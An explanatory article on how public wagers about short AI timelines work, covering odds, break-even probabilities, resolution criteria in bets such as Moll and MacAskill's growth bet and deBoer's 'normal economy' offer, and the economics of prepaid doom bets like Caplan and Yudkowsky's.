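# Betting on short AI timelines: how public wagers work and what they reveal

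## What a public bet on AI timelines is

In 2026 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250. If the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, Colburn will pay him $500, adjusted for inflation.

The bet stems from worry about AI. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, scoffs at the prospect of AI driving humanity extinct. Colburn accepted the same terms that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, did in 2017. People who disagree about how soon AI will become very powerful sometimes make public bets like this for money, a donation to charity, or little more than their reputation.

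Every such bet has the same parts. Here the claim is that the world ends, and the date is 1 January 2030. The resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide who has won. In this bet, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth that day. The stake is what a bettor gives up on losing, and the odds are the ratio of the two sides' stakes. A bet also needs a judge, and anyone alive on the day can judge this one. Its audience is the readers of Caplan's blog, who heard of the bet when he made it and can ask about it in 2030. Caplan paid first, a special arrangement called a prepaid bet, because his opponent expects to have no use for winnings afterwards.

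Most claims are less drastic. In March 2025, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and he later conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the essayist Freddie deBoer, a sceptic, challenged the blogger Scott Alexander to bet on how AI will have changed the world within three years.

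### Why "AGI by 2028" is not yet a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. People with short timelines think very powerful AI is likely within a few years. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary, so bettors have to agree on one for each bet.

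A timeline is best written as probabilities by date. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the pooled forecast on Metaculus, a website where nearly 2,000 people had contributed predictions on the question, was 25% for AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 the same community had put the 50% date about fifty years away. The article also reports that traders on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events, gave OpenAI alone a 40% chance of reaching AGI by 2030. A straight line between the Metaculus figures for 2029 and 2033 gives a little over 30% for anyone in the world reaching AGI by 2030, which is lower than the Kalshi figure for one company. The two groups may disagree about the timeline, or they may just as well be using different definitions of AGI.

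A slogan with a year in it leaves out the probabilities too. Take two invented forecasters, who at least agree on what AGI means:

| Chance of AGI | by end of 2027 | by end of 2028 | by end of 2030 | by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 30% | 45% | 65% |
| Ben | 35% | 60% | 85% | 95% |

Both could say "AGI by 2028" in good faith. Ben would mean that it is more likely than not. Ana would mean that 2028 is the likeliest single year, since 20 points of her probability fall in it, although she thinks the year will probably end without AGI. If it does, that counts somewhat against Ben's forecast and very little against Ana's. Their probabilities, unlike the slogan, also let us calculate what each should expect after that. If there is no other news, Ana's chance of AGI by the end of 2030 drops to 15 in 70, about 21%, while Ben's is still 25 in 40, or 62.5%.

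### Odds, break-even probability and expected gain

Suppose Ben bets Carl, a sceptic, that AGI will exist by the end of 2028. Ben puts up $100 and Carl puts up $300. Ben gains $300 if AGI arrives by then and loses $100 if it doesn't.

A bettor's expected gain is the average result over many such bets, if his own probabilities are right. Write p for the chance that he wins, G for what he then gains and L for what he otherwise loses:

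expected gain = p × G − (1 − p) × L

This comes to zero when p = L / (L + G), the break-even probability, where L is the bettor's possible loss and G is the possible gain. For Ben that is 100 / 400, or 25%, so he should accept if he thinks the probability of AGI by the end of 2028 is higher than that. Carl has $300 to lose and $100 to gain, so his break-even probability is 75%. He wins if there is no AGI by then, so he should accept if he puts the probability of AGI below the same 25%.

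| Belief in AGI by end of 2028 | Expected gain on Ben's side | Expected gain on Carl's side | Side worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$60 | +$60 | Carl's |
| 20% | −$20 | +$20 | Carl's |
| 25% | $0 | $0 | neither |
| 30% | +$20 | −$20 | Ben's |
| 60% | +$140 | −$140 | Ben's |

Each percentage point between a bettor's probability and the break-even probability adds $4, a hundredth of the $400 pot, to his expected profit. If Carl's probability is 10%, he expects to make $60, while Ben, at 60%, expects to make $140. They can't both be right, but each is acting sensibly on his own view. Their expected profits total $200 because their probabilities are 50 points apart. Different odds would divide that $200 differently, and both men would expect to profit at any break-even probability between 10% and 60%.

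Ana, at 30%, would also take Ben's side. An onlooker who knows only that somebody risked $100 to win $300 cannot tell which of them it was, and learns only that the bettor's probability is probably at least 25%. Hanson (1990) reads odds this way in *Could Gambling Save Science*. He imagines Alfred Wegener offering a token bet at 1 to 4 on his theory of continental drift, which geologists dismissed for decades. Wegener would in effect have been saying that his theory had at least a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents would have had to let that number stand or bet against him to push it down.

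The same calculation applies to a small political bet made with real money. In a 2016 Econlib post, a blogger describes a $50 bet at even odds with the journalist Steve Pearlstein, who backed Ted Cruz to win the Republican nomination. At even odds, the break-even probability was 50%. Betting markets put Cruz's chance at about 10%, which gave the blogger an expected profit of about $40. When Cruz's chance peaked at 34%, the expected profit was still $16. The blogger, who won, conceded that Pearlstein probably knew more than the markets, but not enough to raise the probability from 10% to more than 50%.

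All this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a bettor whether the claim turns out to be true or false, which is often not the case for bets on transformative AI.

### The case for betting

In *The Silence of the Bets*, published on Bet On It, Caplan argues that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and to work out who is right. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

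Some of the benefit of a bet comes before anyone wins, because two people must first agree on something they can check. Hanson quotes a challenge from about 1651 by physicians whom the medical schools had shut out. To settle the wager, they proposed something very like a randomised trial. They would divide 200 or 500 poor people with fevers by lot, let each side treat half, and count the funerals, with 300 florins deposited on both sides.

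But a checkable question may not be the one the parties were arguing about, as the best-known wager of this kind shows. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected growing populations to exhaust the planet's resources, and the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to keep them cheap. In 1980 Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), the two put $200 on each, and they agreed that in September 1990 the loser would pay the change in the basket's inflation-adjusted price. All five prices fell, and Simon received a cheque for $576.07, as Weeks recounts in *The Bet*. Meadows quotes Ehrlich as saying that the bet "doesn't mean anything" and that the prices would go up eventually. He had a point about the ten years, because Simon's original challenge had concerned prices "in the long run", and over a decade business cycles, cartels and politics can affect prices more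 than scarcity does. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet over all 98 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), took each metal separately and found a roughly even split. A large rise in one metal's price can raise the price of the whole basket, which may explain part of the difference. She still sides with Simon, because prices have barely changed since 1900 while the world has come to produce 40 times as much copper a year. Her conclusion rests on a century of data, to which the result of the original bet adds very little.

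The argument about honesty is stronger. Shortly before the 2012 US election, the television host Joe Scarborough called the forecaster Nate Silver a joke for giving Barack Obama a 73.6% chance in what Scarborough considered a 50-50 race. Silver offered him a $1,000 bet, later raised to $2,000, with the money going to the Red Cross (The Week, *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*). The public editor of the *New York Times*, which carried Silver's blog, thought the offer would help critics paint him as a partisan. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that Silver didn't need to back Obama. At the odds his model implied, between 3 and 4 to 1, Silver should have been willing to take either side and could have let a coin toss decide, because both sides of a bet have an expected gain of zero at the forecaster's own probability.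 Tabarrok's title refers to his point that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs an honest speaker.

A bet costs a speaker more, on average, if he is exaggerating than if he means what he says. Suppose he tells his audience that AGI by the end of 2028 is 80% likely, and a sceptic offers him a bet in which he risks $300 to win $100. He breaks even if the probability is 75%. If he believes his 80%, he expects to gain $20, but if he privately believes 30%, he expects to lose $180. The $200 difference is effectively a tax on exaggeration. The tax shrinks with the stakes. If he risks $3 to win $1, it is only $2, which won't deter anyone who gets attention by exaggerating. A bet that small can deter him only through how his audience reacts. In *Bets and Beliefs*, on Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok adds that the tax should also reduce the supply of bullshit, because people who may have to bet think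 more carefully. He grants that it can fail, as it did with one bettor whose bets revealed nothing about his beliefs because he had arranged his positions so that he could not lose.

Hanson cares more about the record that bets leave. He complains that academia rewards a good story over being right, and proposes that scholars "put up or shut up" by attaching at least token bets to their claims while somebody keeps statistics on how they do. His example is Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of the weather, who had been betting since 1988 against a bookmaker who took his odds from the British weather service. Over six months, Corbyn made about 25 bets a month and won 80% of them. The weather service still declined to take him seriously, so a good record evidently doesn't guarantee attention. But about 150 bets at someone else's odds are far better evidence of skill than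 the single bet that paid $576.07.

Tyler Cowen, the economist who writes *Marginal Revolution* with Tabarrok, disagrees because he fears that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan answers in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. That seems right for a pundit who has repeated the same date for years, but less so for someone trying out a view for the first time. Ehrlich called bets "a poor way to settle disputes about the human future". Caplan quotes him in Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?* and replies that bets are a great way to make people tone down their rhetoric, which can be true even if Ehrlich is right.

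### Four ways to commit to a forecast

A money bet can be private. In Hanson's example, John and Mary disagree about whether it will rain on Monday, so each gives $5 to a trusted friend, who will give all $10 to the winner. If the sum is large enough that losing it would hurt, both have good reason to be honest with themselves. Nobody else learns anything from the bet, and losing doesn't harm the loser's reputation.

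In a public bet with a small stake, the parties mainly risk their standing, since few people would change their view of human extinction for $250. How much standing they risk depends on how onlookers treat a loser. Caplan has sworn a "Bettor's Oath" not to shame opponents he beats, because he thinks a losing bettor has more honour than people who only talk. His rule probably brings in more bettors, but it also reduces the harm to their reputation if they are wrong. The odds, as well as the size of the stake, affect how much confidence a bet shows. Simon, in *The Art of Forecasting* (1994), offered the economist McCloskey 51 to 49 on raw-material prices, remarking that an even-money offer would have been no evidence of confidence. By the break-even formula, 51 to 49 is only slightly better evidence, since it implies a belief just above 51%, though Simon hinted that he might go higher if pushed.

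A scored forecast needs no opponent. The forecaster publishes a probability, and a formula called a scoring rule grades it once the outcome is known. Ana's 30% and Ben's 60% would earn different grades, whereas the $100 bet would have treated them alike. Simpler tallies that record only hits and misses can't properly grade someone who said 30%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps such a tally for prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of eleven, with one hit. Because it sets out to log the loudest claims, that hit rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

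With a market position, the forecaster buys or sells something whose price depends on the outcome. Hanson imagines a coupon that pays $10 if it rains on Monday. If it trades at $3.20, the market's rough estimate of the chance of rain is 32%, and anyone who thinks rain is more likely can buy. The holder can also sell before Monday, so a trader may profit because other people changed their minds, whether or not it rains. Two people with an ordinary bet usually have to wait for the date. The distinction isn't sharp, though. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the metals wager as Simon's short sale of Ehrlich's portfolio, a trade that pays off when prices fall. Ehrlich could lose at most his $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

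Cowen would go further and ask commentators to disclose their investments, which he regards as their real bets. Caplan objects that a portfolio reflects views on only a narrow range of questions and bundles those views tightly together. Someone who holds shares in a chip maker may expect AGI by 2028, or may expect only that companies will keep buying chips.

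## Writing terms that can be judged

A bet that AI will make the economy explode is too vague to judge. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill spent two days on the social network X working out terms that could be judged. Three other people joined them, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms all five agreed to. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. His side put up $60,000 against $240,000, so its break-even probability is 20%.

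Turning a vague claim into resolution criteria requires choosing an indicator, a threshold, a date, a data source and a rule for disputes. The indicator here, real GDP per person, had two flaws. If a deep recession cut it from 100 to 88 and it recovered to 102 a year later, it would have grown 16% in that year, although the country would be only 2% richer than before the recession. Moll addressed this by measuring growth from the previous peak. MacAskill added that only human beings count as population, in case statisticians ever include AI systems. Including them would lower output per person however fast output grew.

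The bet relies on a single numbered series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts. The BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter and keeps revising them for years, so the terms also specify which estimate counts. The five agreed that a release showing 15% growth settles the bet immediately, unless the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, in which case they wait for the third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. A first estimate of 15.6% would therefore pay MacAskill's side even if the BEA later cut the figure to 14.9%. The dispute rule is weaker because it relies on a neutral arbiter to decide if, for example, the BEA abandons the series, and the bettors have not chosen one yet. They may have to agree on a person when they already disagree about the result.

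Despite the title, the terms don't require AI to cause the growth. Growth of 15% above the previous peak wins the bet, whatever produced it. This omission does little harm at that threshold, since few things besides AI could make a rich country grow so fast.

### What to measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which an AI model gets a score. Benchmarks appeal to bettors because anyone can look up the result, and Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu built a well-known bet largely out of such milestones. But a score measures performance only on those problems, and it can overstate or understate a model's ability. Suppose the bet requires a score of 75%, and a model that can solve 60% of such problems has already seen the answers to 40% of the test problems in its training data, a fault called contamination. It gets those right and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 76% and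 the short-timelines side wins. If the threshold is instead 95% and the answer key is wrong for 6% of the problems, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 94% and the sceptic wins.

Bettors can protect themselves by requiring that the test's questions be secret, naming the version of the test and saying who has to run it. They also need to decide in advance which version counts if the test's makers correct it. The old version would still contain the errors, but the new one may be easier or harder than the test on which they based their odds.

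Named tasks are usually closer than test scores to what the two sides are arguing about. Daniel Litt's bet concerned a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, which is easier to care about than a test score but harder to check, because somebody has to decide what is worthy. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage also need judges for the list of tasks they bet on. A system might also manage a task once, at enormous cost and with a human choosing the best of a hundred attempts. Unless the terms set a success rate, a budget and a limit on human help, both sides can then claim to have won.

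Company revenue shows whether customers will pay for AI, but firms can report it in several ways. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion to $3 billion over a year, it has sold about $24 billion, but it can announce "annualised" revenue of $36 billion by multiplying the last month by twelve. It can also reach a bet's threshold by buying a rival. The short-timelines side can also lose a revenue bet if competition pushes prices down, even as people use AI more. Using audited accounts for a stated year, excluding revenue from acquisitions, would solve the first two problems but not the problem of falling prices.

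Economic statistics come from agencies with no stake in the bet, and they measure the effects that people say they expect, but they lag behind AI's capabilities. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks it as likely as not that AI will then take ten years or more to actually do even half of those jobs. Someone with his views could be right about the date of AGI and still lose a bet on GDP because the economic effects came a decade later.

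### DeBoer's "normal" economy

Freddie deBoer chose economic statistics anyway when he offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. In the offer, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, he explains that these statistics are more or less objective, while AGI has no scientific definition and so "let[s] people move the goalposts endlessly". He wins only if all 17 of his conditions hold. Manifold, a prediction market whose users trade in play money, lists them in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* and lets users trade on each one separately in *Will the US economy still be "normal"*. The prices below, from early March 2026, are the traders' rough probabilities that each condition will hold.

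| Condition for deBoer to win | Price |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| Labour force participation at ages 25 to 54 is at least 68% | 87% |
| No single occupational category has lost 50% or more of its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Labour productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
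| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| Consumer price inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Employment in professional and business services has fallen by at most 35% | 87% |
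| Employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers together has fallen by at most 45% | 85% |
| The median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs has fallen by at most 60% | 92% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high school education | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 87% |
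| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | 88% |

Many readers thought these limits absurdly generous. Unemployment could reach 17%, near the level of the Great Depression, and deBoer would still call the economy normal. He replied under Kling's post that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had struggled to find thresholds that wouldn't make him lose because of some other catastrophe. He has this difficulty because he is betting on the economy rather than on AI. A war or financial crash unrelated to AI could make him lose the $5,000. The wide limits protect him from this, but a good deal of AI disruption would also count as normal under them.

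The GDP limit adds almost nothing to the productivity limit. The terms allow GDP to grow by up to 35% over the three years, but productivity, or output per hour worked, by only 20%. If productivity rose by 20%, GDP could reach its limit only if Americans also worked about 12% more hours. Without that increase in hours, deBoer would lose on productivity well before he lost on GDP.

The date is also a problem because the Census Bureau publishes each year's household incomes the following September. On 14 February 2029, its latest figures will describe 2027, so deBoer would still pass that part of the test even if AI upended incomes throughout 2028. The terms don't specify a source for the Gini coefficient or the top shares of income and wealth either, though the limits are so wide that the choice probably won't matter.

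deBoer's condition on jobs ruled out a 50% loss in any "BLS occupational category". The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts jobs into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and Manifold's traders disagreed about which he meant. The number of categories matters. If each category independently had a 0.1% chance of halving within three years, the chance that at least one did so would be about 2% with 23 categories and 55% with 800. One trader pointed to interpreters and translators, a detailed occupation already under pressure from AI. Kling called the condition rash, because a tiny category could fall from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 and lose deBoer the whole bet. The LessWrong user zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, sides with deBoer on everything except this condition, for the same reason. Naming the 23 major groups or setting a minimum size would have fixed the problem.

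Even then, a category can change size because it has been redefined. A Manifold user noted that the BLS had expected healthcare support jobs to grow by 23% between 2014 and 2024, but they grew by 88%. Much of the difference probably comes from a 2018 revision of the job codes, which moved personal care aides into that group. Another revision could halve a category without anyone losing a job, so terms like deBoer's need a rule for reclassification.

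Alexander didn't accept. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that such large economic effects might take a few more years. He offered a later date instead: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to one that is easier to defend, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), which reported on 18 February that the bet was still unsettled. The later date fits the beliefs Alexander set out in more detail that June. On those figures, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and then takes over half of knowledge work within three years is about 6%, if the two are independent. Even then, the three years could end after deBoer's deadline.

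But to make "the same bet for 2036", the two men would have had to rewrite nearly every threshold along with the date. Productivity growth of 20% is a boom over three years but only 1.8% a year over ten. TBPN Digest gives American productivity growth as 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. At the 2025 rate, productivity would grow 31% in ten years, and deBoer would lose even though most people would consider the economy healthy and rather ordinary.

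### When every condition must hold

DeBoer wins only if all 17 conditions hold, so Alexander would need only one to fail. If the conditions are independent and each has a 97% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.97^17, or about 60%. At 99% each it is 84%, and at 90% it is 17%. DeBoer would need an average of at least 96% per condition for an even-money bet to be worth taking.

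The conditions aren't independent, however. If there were a 5% chance of a great upheaval in which each condition had a 60% chance of failing, and no condition could fail otherwise, each would still hold with a probability of 97%, as before. But all the failures would fall in the same 5% of futures, so deBoer would win about 95% of the time instead of 60%. Something like this is plausible for the real list, since an economy with 18% unemployment would probably also have lost many professional jobs and much of its stock market value.

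Manifold's traders priced the whole set at 61% in late February 2026. Kling's own estimate was about 60%, leaving aside the problem with the job categories. Multiplying the 17 individual prices in the table gives only 8%. The whole set can't be likelier than its least likely condition, the job-category one at 71%, so 61% is close to the maximum consistent with the individual prices. Those prices also imply that 2.3 conditions will fail on average, whether or not the conditions are correlated. If there is only a 39% chance that any condition fails, then an average of about six must fail when at least one does.

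Some of this is probably an artefact of the market. Between early March and mid-April, only two of the 17 single prices on Manifold moved, one by two points and the other by one. Few traders will tie up play money until 2029 to push a price from 92% to 99%, so a price of 92% for the Gini condition is weak evidence of a real 8% risk. If the true figure were 99% for every condition except productivity and job categories, and those two prices were right, multiplying the probabilities would give 48% even with no correlation. The gap between 8% and 61% is therefore due partly to correlation and partly to stale prices, and we can't work out how much is due to each from the prices alone.

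### Leaving the question to a platform

Bettors can use a question from a forecasting site instead of writing their own. Vasco Grilo, who has much longer AI timelines than many of his opponents, has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000, in January 2025 dollars, on a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI. He pays if the question resolves unambiguously by the end of 2028, and the other side pays him if it has not resolved by then.

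The arrangement gives both sides a detailed definition and a judge with no stake in the bet. Its weakness is that the question is how long superintelligent AI will take to follow the first "weakly general" AI, so the result also depends on how that earlier system is defined. Critics of the offer worried that Metaculus might be unable to resolve the question cleanly even if superintelligence had plainly arrived. Grilo answered that an ambiguous resolution would favor neither side, since nobody would pay.

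That covers a question that Metaculus closes as ambiguous, but not one that stays open. To win, the short-timelines side needs superintelligence to arrive, the website to keep running afterward, and its staff to resolve the question, all before 2029. A breakthrough in December 2028 would leave the staff a few weeks to do so. Suppose Ben, the invented forecaster with short timelines, thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives by the deadline. In a plain $10,000 bet at even odds, he would expect to gain $2,000. Now suppose that, if it does arrive, there is an 80% chance of a clean resolution in time, a 10% chance of an ambiguous one, and a 10% chance that the question is still open at the deadline. He then wins 48% of the time and loses 46%, so his expected gain falls to $200.

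Grilo was willing to move the deadline, which would help. A better fix is to base the outcome on when the event happens rather than when Metaculus resolves the question, allow some months for a ruling, and name someone to make it if the site is gone.

### Who decides

The opposite approach is to trust a person to judge the bet from the start. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan gives the terms of a wager that he will judge himself. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects AI to transform the world economy but doesn't know whether for good or ill. He wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, the world's real output is at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

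In return, Karnofsky gets a generous standard. Caplan need only find it plausible that output passed one of the limits "conceptually, as opposed to officially". He has promised to count production that official statistics would miss, such as autonomous AI systems building things in outer space for their own purposes. Under Moll and MacAskill's terms, production that the BEA doesn't count can't win MacAskill the bet.

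Mechanical criteria work best when the world stays close enough to the present for the statistics to keep their meaning. In a bet on transformative AI, this is more likely if the sceptic wins. The short-timelines side therefore has more reason to want a human judge, although the judge needn't be the opponent. A judge can also use discretion when a result narrowly misses the threshold. One of Caplan's readers joked that world output might stop at 3.99 times its 2024 level. Karnofsky would lose under a mechanical rule, but a judge might well find it plausible that the true figure was 4.

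Caplan and Karnofsky also planned for the judge's absence. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled, no money changes hands, but the bet still gets an official winner. Caplan has named three backup adjudicators in order of priority. Moll, MacAskill and their fellow bettors left the choice of arbiter until later, and could have made a similar list.

### If people slow AI down on purpose

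Neither of these bets has a clause for a deliberate slowdown. If governments halted AI research in 2027 because it was becoming dangerous, and growth stayed ordinary as a result, MacAskill would have to pay Moll just as if the technology had failed to deliver. Alexander states that his forecasts assume no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. He also thinks there is about a 40% chance that the US and China agree on a well-designed pause before AI could overpower humanity. A bet that used his published probabilities as odds but left out these assumptions would be worse for him than it appears.

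Suppose a bettor thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody interferes, but also sees a 25% chance of a pause that would prevent it. His overall probability is 45%. At even odds, he should refuse an ordinary bet on AGI arriving by that date but accept one that is void if there is a pause, even though his view of the technology is the same in both cases.

A clause that cancels the bet if AI development is paused or slowed needs terms as exact as the rest of the bet. A treaty that caps the size of training runs clearly counts as a slowdown, but one company holding back one model probably shouldn't, and a law that only adds paperwork might or might not. Once the deadline is near, the short-timelines side will want to call almost any delay a pause. Bettors could require a signed agreement between named governments that lasts at least six months. They could also extend the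 deadline by the length of the pause instead of cancelling the bet, so that a losing bettor has less to gain from claiming one.

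## Paying a winner who expects money to lose its value

Exact terms don't help a bettor who expects money to be useless by the time he wins. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked readers of the forum LessWrong how he could bet on his short timelines. He thought there was about a 50% chance that a "point of no return" would come by 2030, after which nobody could influence how AI turned out. He valued money as a way to influence that outcome, so winnings that arrived later would be worth almost nothing to him, even at better odds.

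The sceptic could pay first. One reader suggested $100 immediately in exchange for $1,000 in 2035, or nearly 17% interest a year. Kokotajlo replied that he had already made such a bet, but that a low-interest loan was strictly better. A lender would give him the same $100 and ask for perhaps $130 back, which is less than 2% a year. He also wasn't short of money and would rather have won help with his work.

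Another reader asked Kokotajlo whether he would want money for himself and his family if the decline after the point of no return was slow. He thought he would get by. People who would enjoy spending money in the last years have more reason to take payment in advance, though a low-interest loan would suit them better too.

### Three prepaid bets

Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans don't control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and Caplan published them in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world. If people still seem to be walking around on the Earth, neither side may argue that they live in a simulation or that an AI has deceived them. Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if the heir inherits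 more than $200 from him. Caplan would happily have dropped the condition about what ended the world, because he can't collect his winnings if the world ends for any reason.

Caplan's 2026 bet with Greg Colbourn, whose name he spells Colburn, has the same structure but much less time to run. Colbourn had already made a larger bet with Vasco Grilo, who also made the standing offer on the Metaculus question. Grilo (2024) sets out the terms in full in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028. Grilo intends the money for animal welfare and named The Humane League as the recipient if he dies first.

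| Bet | Paid at the start | Due if the world survives | Time between payments | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 years | 21% |

The last column gives the annual interest rate, above inflation, at which the first payment would grow into the second. Caplan described his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 by investing it. He thought rates that high were unlikely, but much more likely than the end of the world.

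### What the pessimist has to believe

Let the pessimist receive X now and owe R after T years, with both sums adjusted for inflation. Let p be his probability that the world ends before he has to pay, and r the real return he could earn on his money in the meantime. He will have to pay R with probability 1 − p. To cover a payment of R in T years, he would have to set aside R / (1 + r)^T today, so

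expected gain = X − (1 − p) × R / (1 + r)^T

This is positive when

p > 1 − X(1 + r)^T / R

For Colbourn's bet with Caplan, X is $250, R is $500 and T is 3.7. At a return of 5% a year, $250 would grow to about $300, so the break-even probability is 1 − 300/500, or 40%. Grilo's bet gives almost the same figure. Yudkowsky's break-even probability is about 6%, because he had 13 years to earn a return on the $100.

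These figures depend heavily on r. If Yudkowsky could earn only 2%, he needed a probability of 35% rather than 6%. A borrower who expects to double his money before the repayment date gains even if he is certain that the world will survive. Colbourn said he expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double in value by 2028 if people were still around, so on his own assumptions the bet was worth taking at any probability of doom.

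The p in the formula is a probability of extinction, which can be low even for someone with very short timelines. Take a forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and thinks that, if it does, it has a 20% chance of killing everyone before the repayment date. Her p is 12%. On Caplan's 2026 terms, at a 5% return, she would lose about $117 on average, so she should refuse. For Kokotajlo, p would be the probability that the point of no return had passed by the repayment date. If it had, people might still be alive and he would still have to pay, but he would no longer care about the money.

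### Why a loan is better

If Colbourn borrowed $250 from a bank at 10% above inflation, he would owe about $356 after 3.7 years instead of the $500 he owes Caplan. If the world ends, he pays neither of them. If it survives, he is $144 better off with the bank. Write i for the real interest rate on the loan. The loan's average advantage over the bet on the repayment date is

(1 − p) × (R − X(1 + i)^T)

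If the loan is cheaper than the bet, its advantage shrinks as p rises but stays positive for every p below 100%. Somebody almost certain of doom gains almost the same from either, while somebody who thinks doom unlikely should avoid the bet. Yudkowsky's rate of 5.5% was much more competitive, since many people pay more than that for an unsecured loan.

Caplan uses this argument against the pessimists, remarking that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years. The objection is somewhat persuasive against anyone who claims to be nearly certain. But a pessimist who puts the chance of doom at 50% would still owe the money in half of the futures he expects, and banks limit loans according to what a borrower earns or owns. Colbourn, who in 2024 thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", planned to keep about half of his money for the long term.

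### Why Colbourn bet anyway

A commenter under Grilo's post told Colbourn that he could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose the collateral if the lending platform failed.

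The interest rate alone doesn't justify the bet. Even at 15% throughout, a €10,000 loan would have grown into a debt of about €16,700, less than the €20,000 plus inflation that he promised Grilo. A better reason is that Grilo didn't ask for collateral.

Colbourn's main reason was publicity. He wanted to show how serious he was, and thought another token sum would have little impact after Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky. He offered to bet up to $250,000, and would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI to advance faster, because betting against someone who already took the risks seriously made a weaker statement. He also believed that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as the same sum in 2028. A bank loan could have supplied the money, but it wouldn't have started a long public argument about whether he was right. Because he had these other motives, the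 €10,000 is weaker evidence that he put the chance of extinction above 40% than the formula implies. Another commenter thought it slightly bad to present bets as statements of belief when their real purpose is marketing.

The lender has to worry about default. Grilo estimated that the €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 in shares, so he needed at least a 60% chance of receiving the €20,000 to match that. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, so practically the only risk was that Colbourn would be unable or unwilling to pay. He expected to receive 90% of the €20,000 on average, or €18,000. For him, the bet was a high-interest personal loan, and the profit would go to helping chickens.

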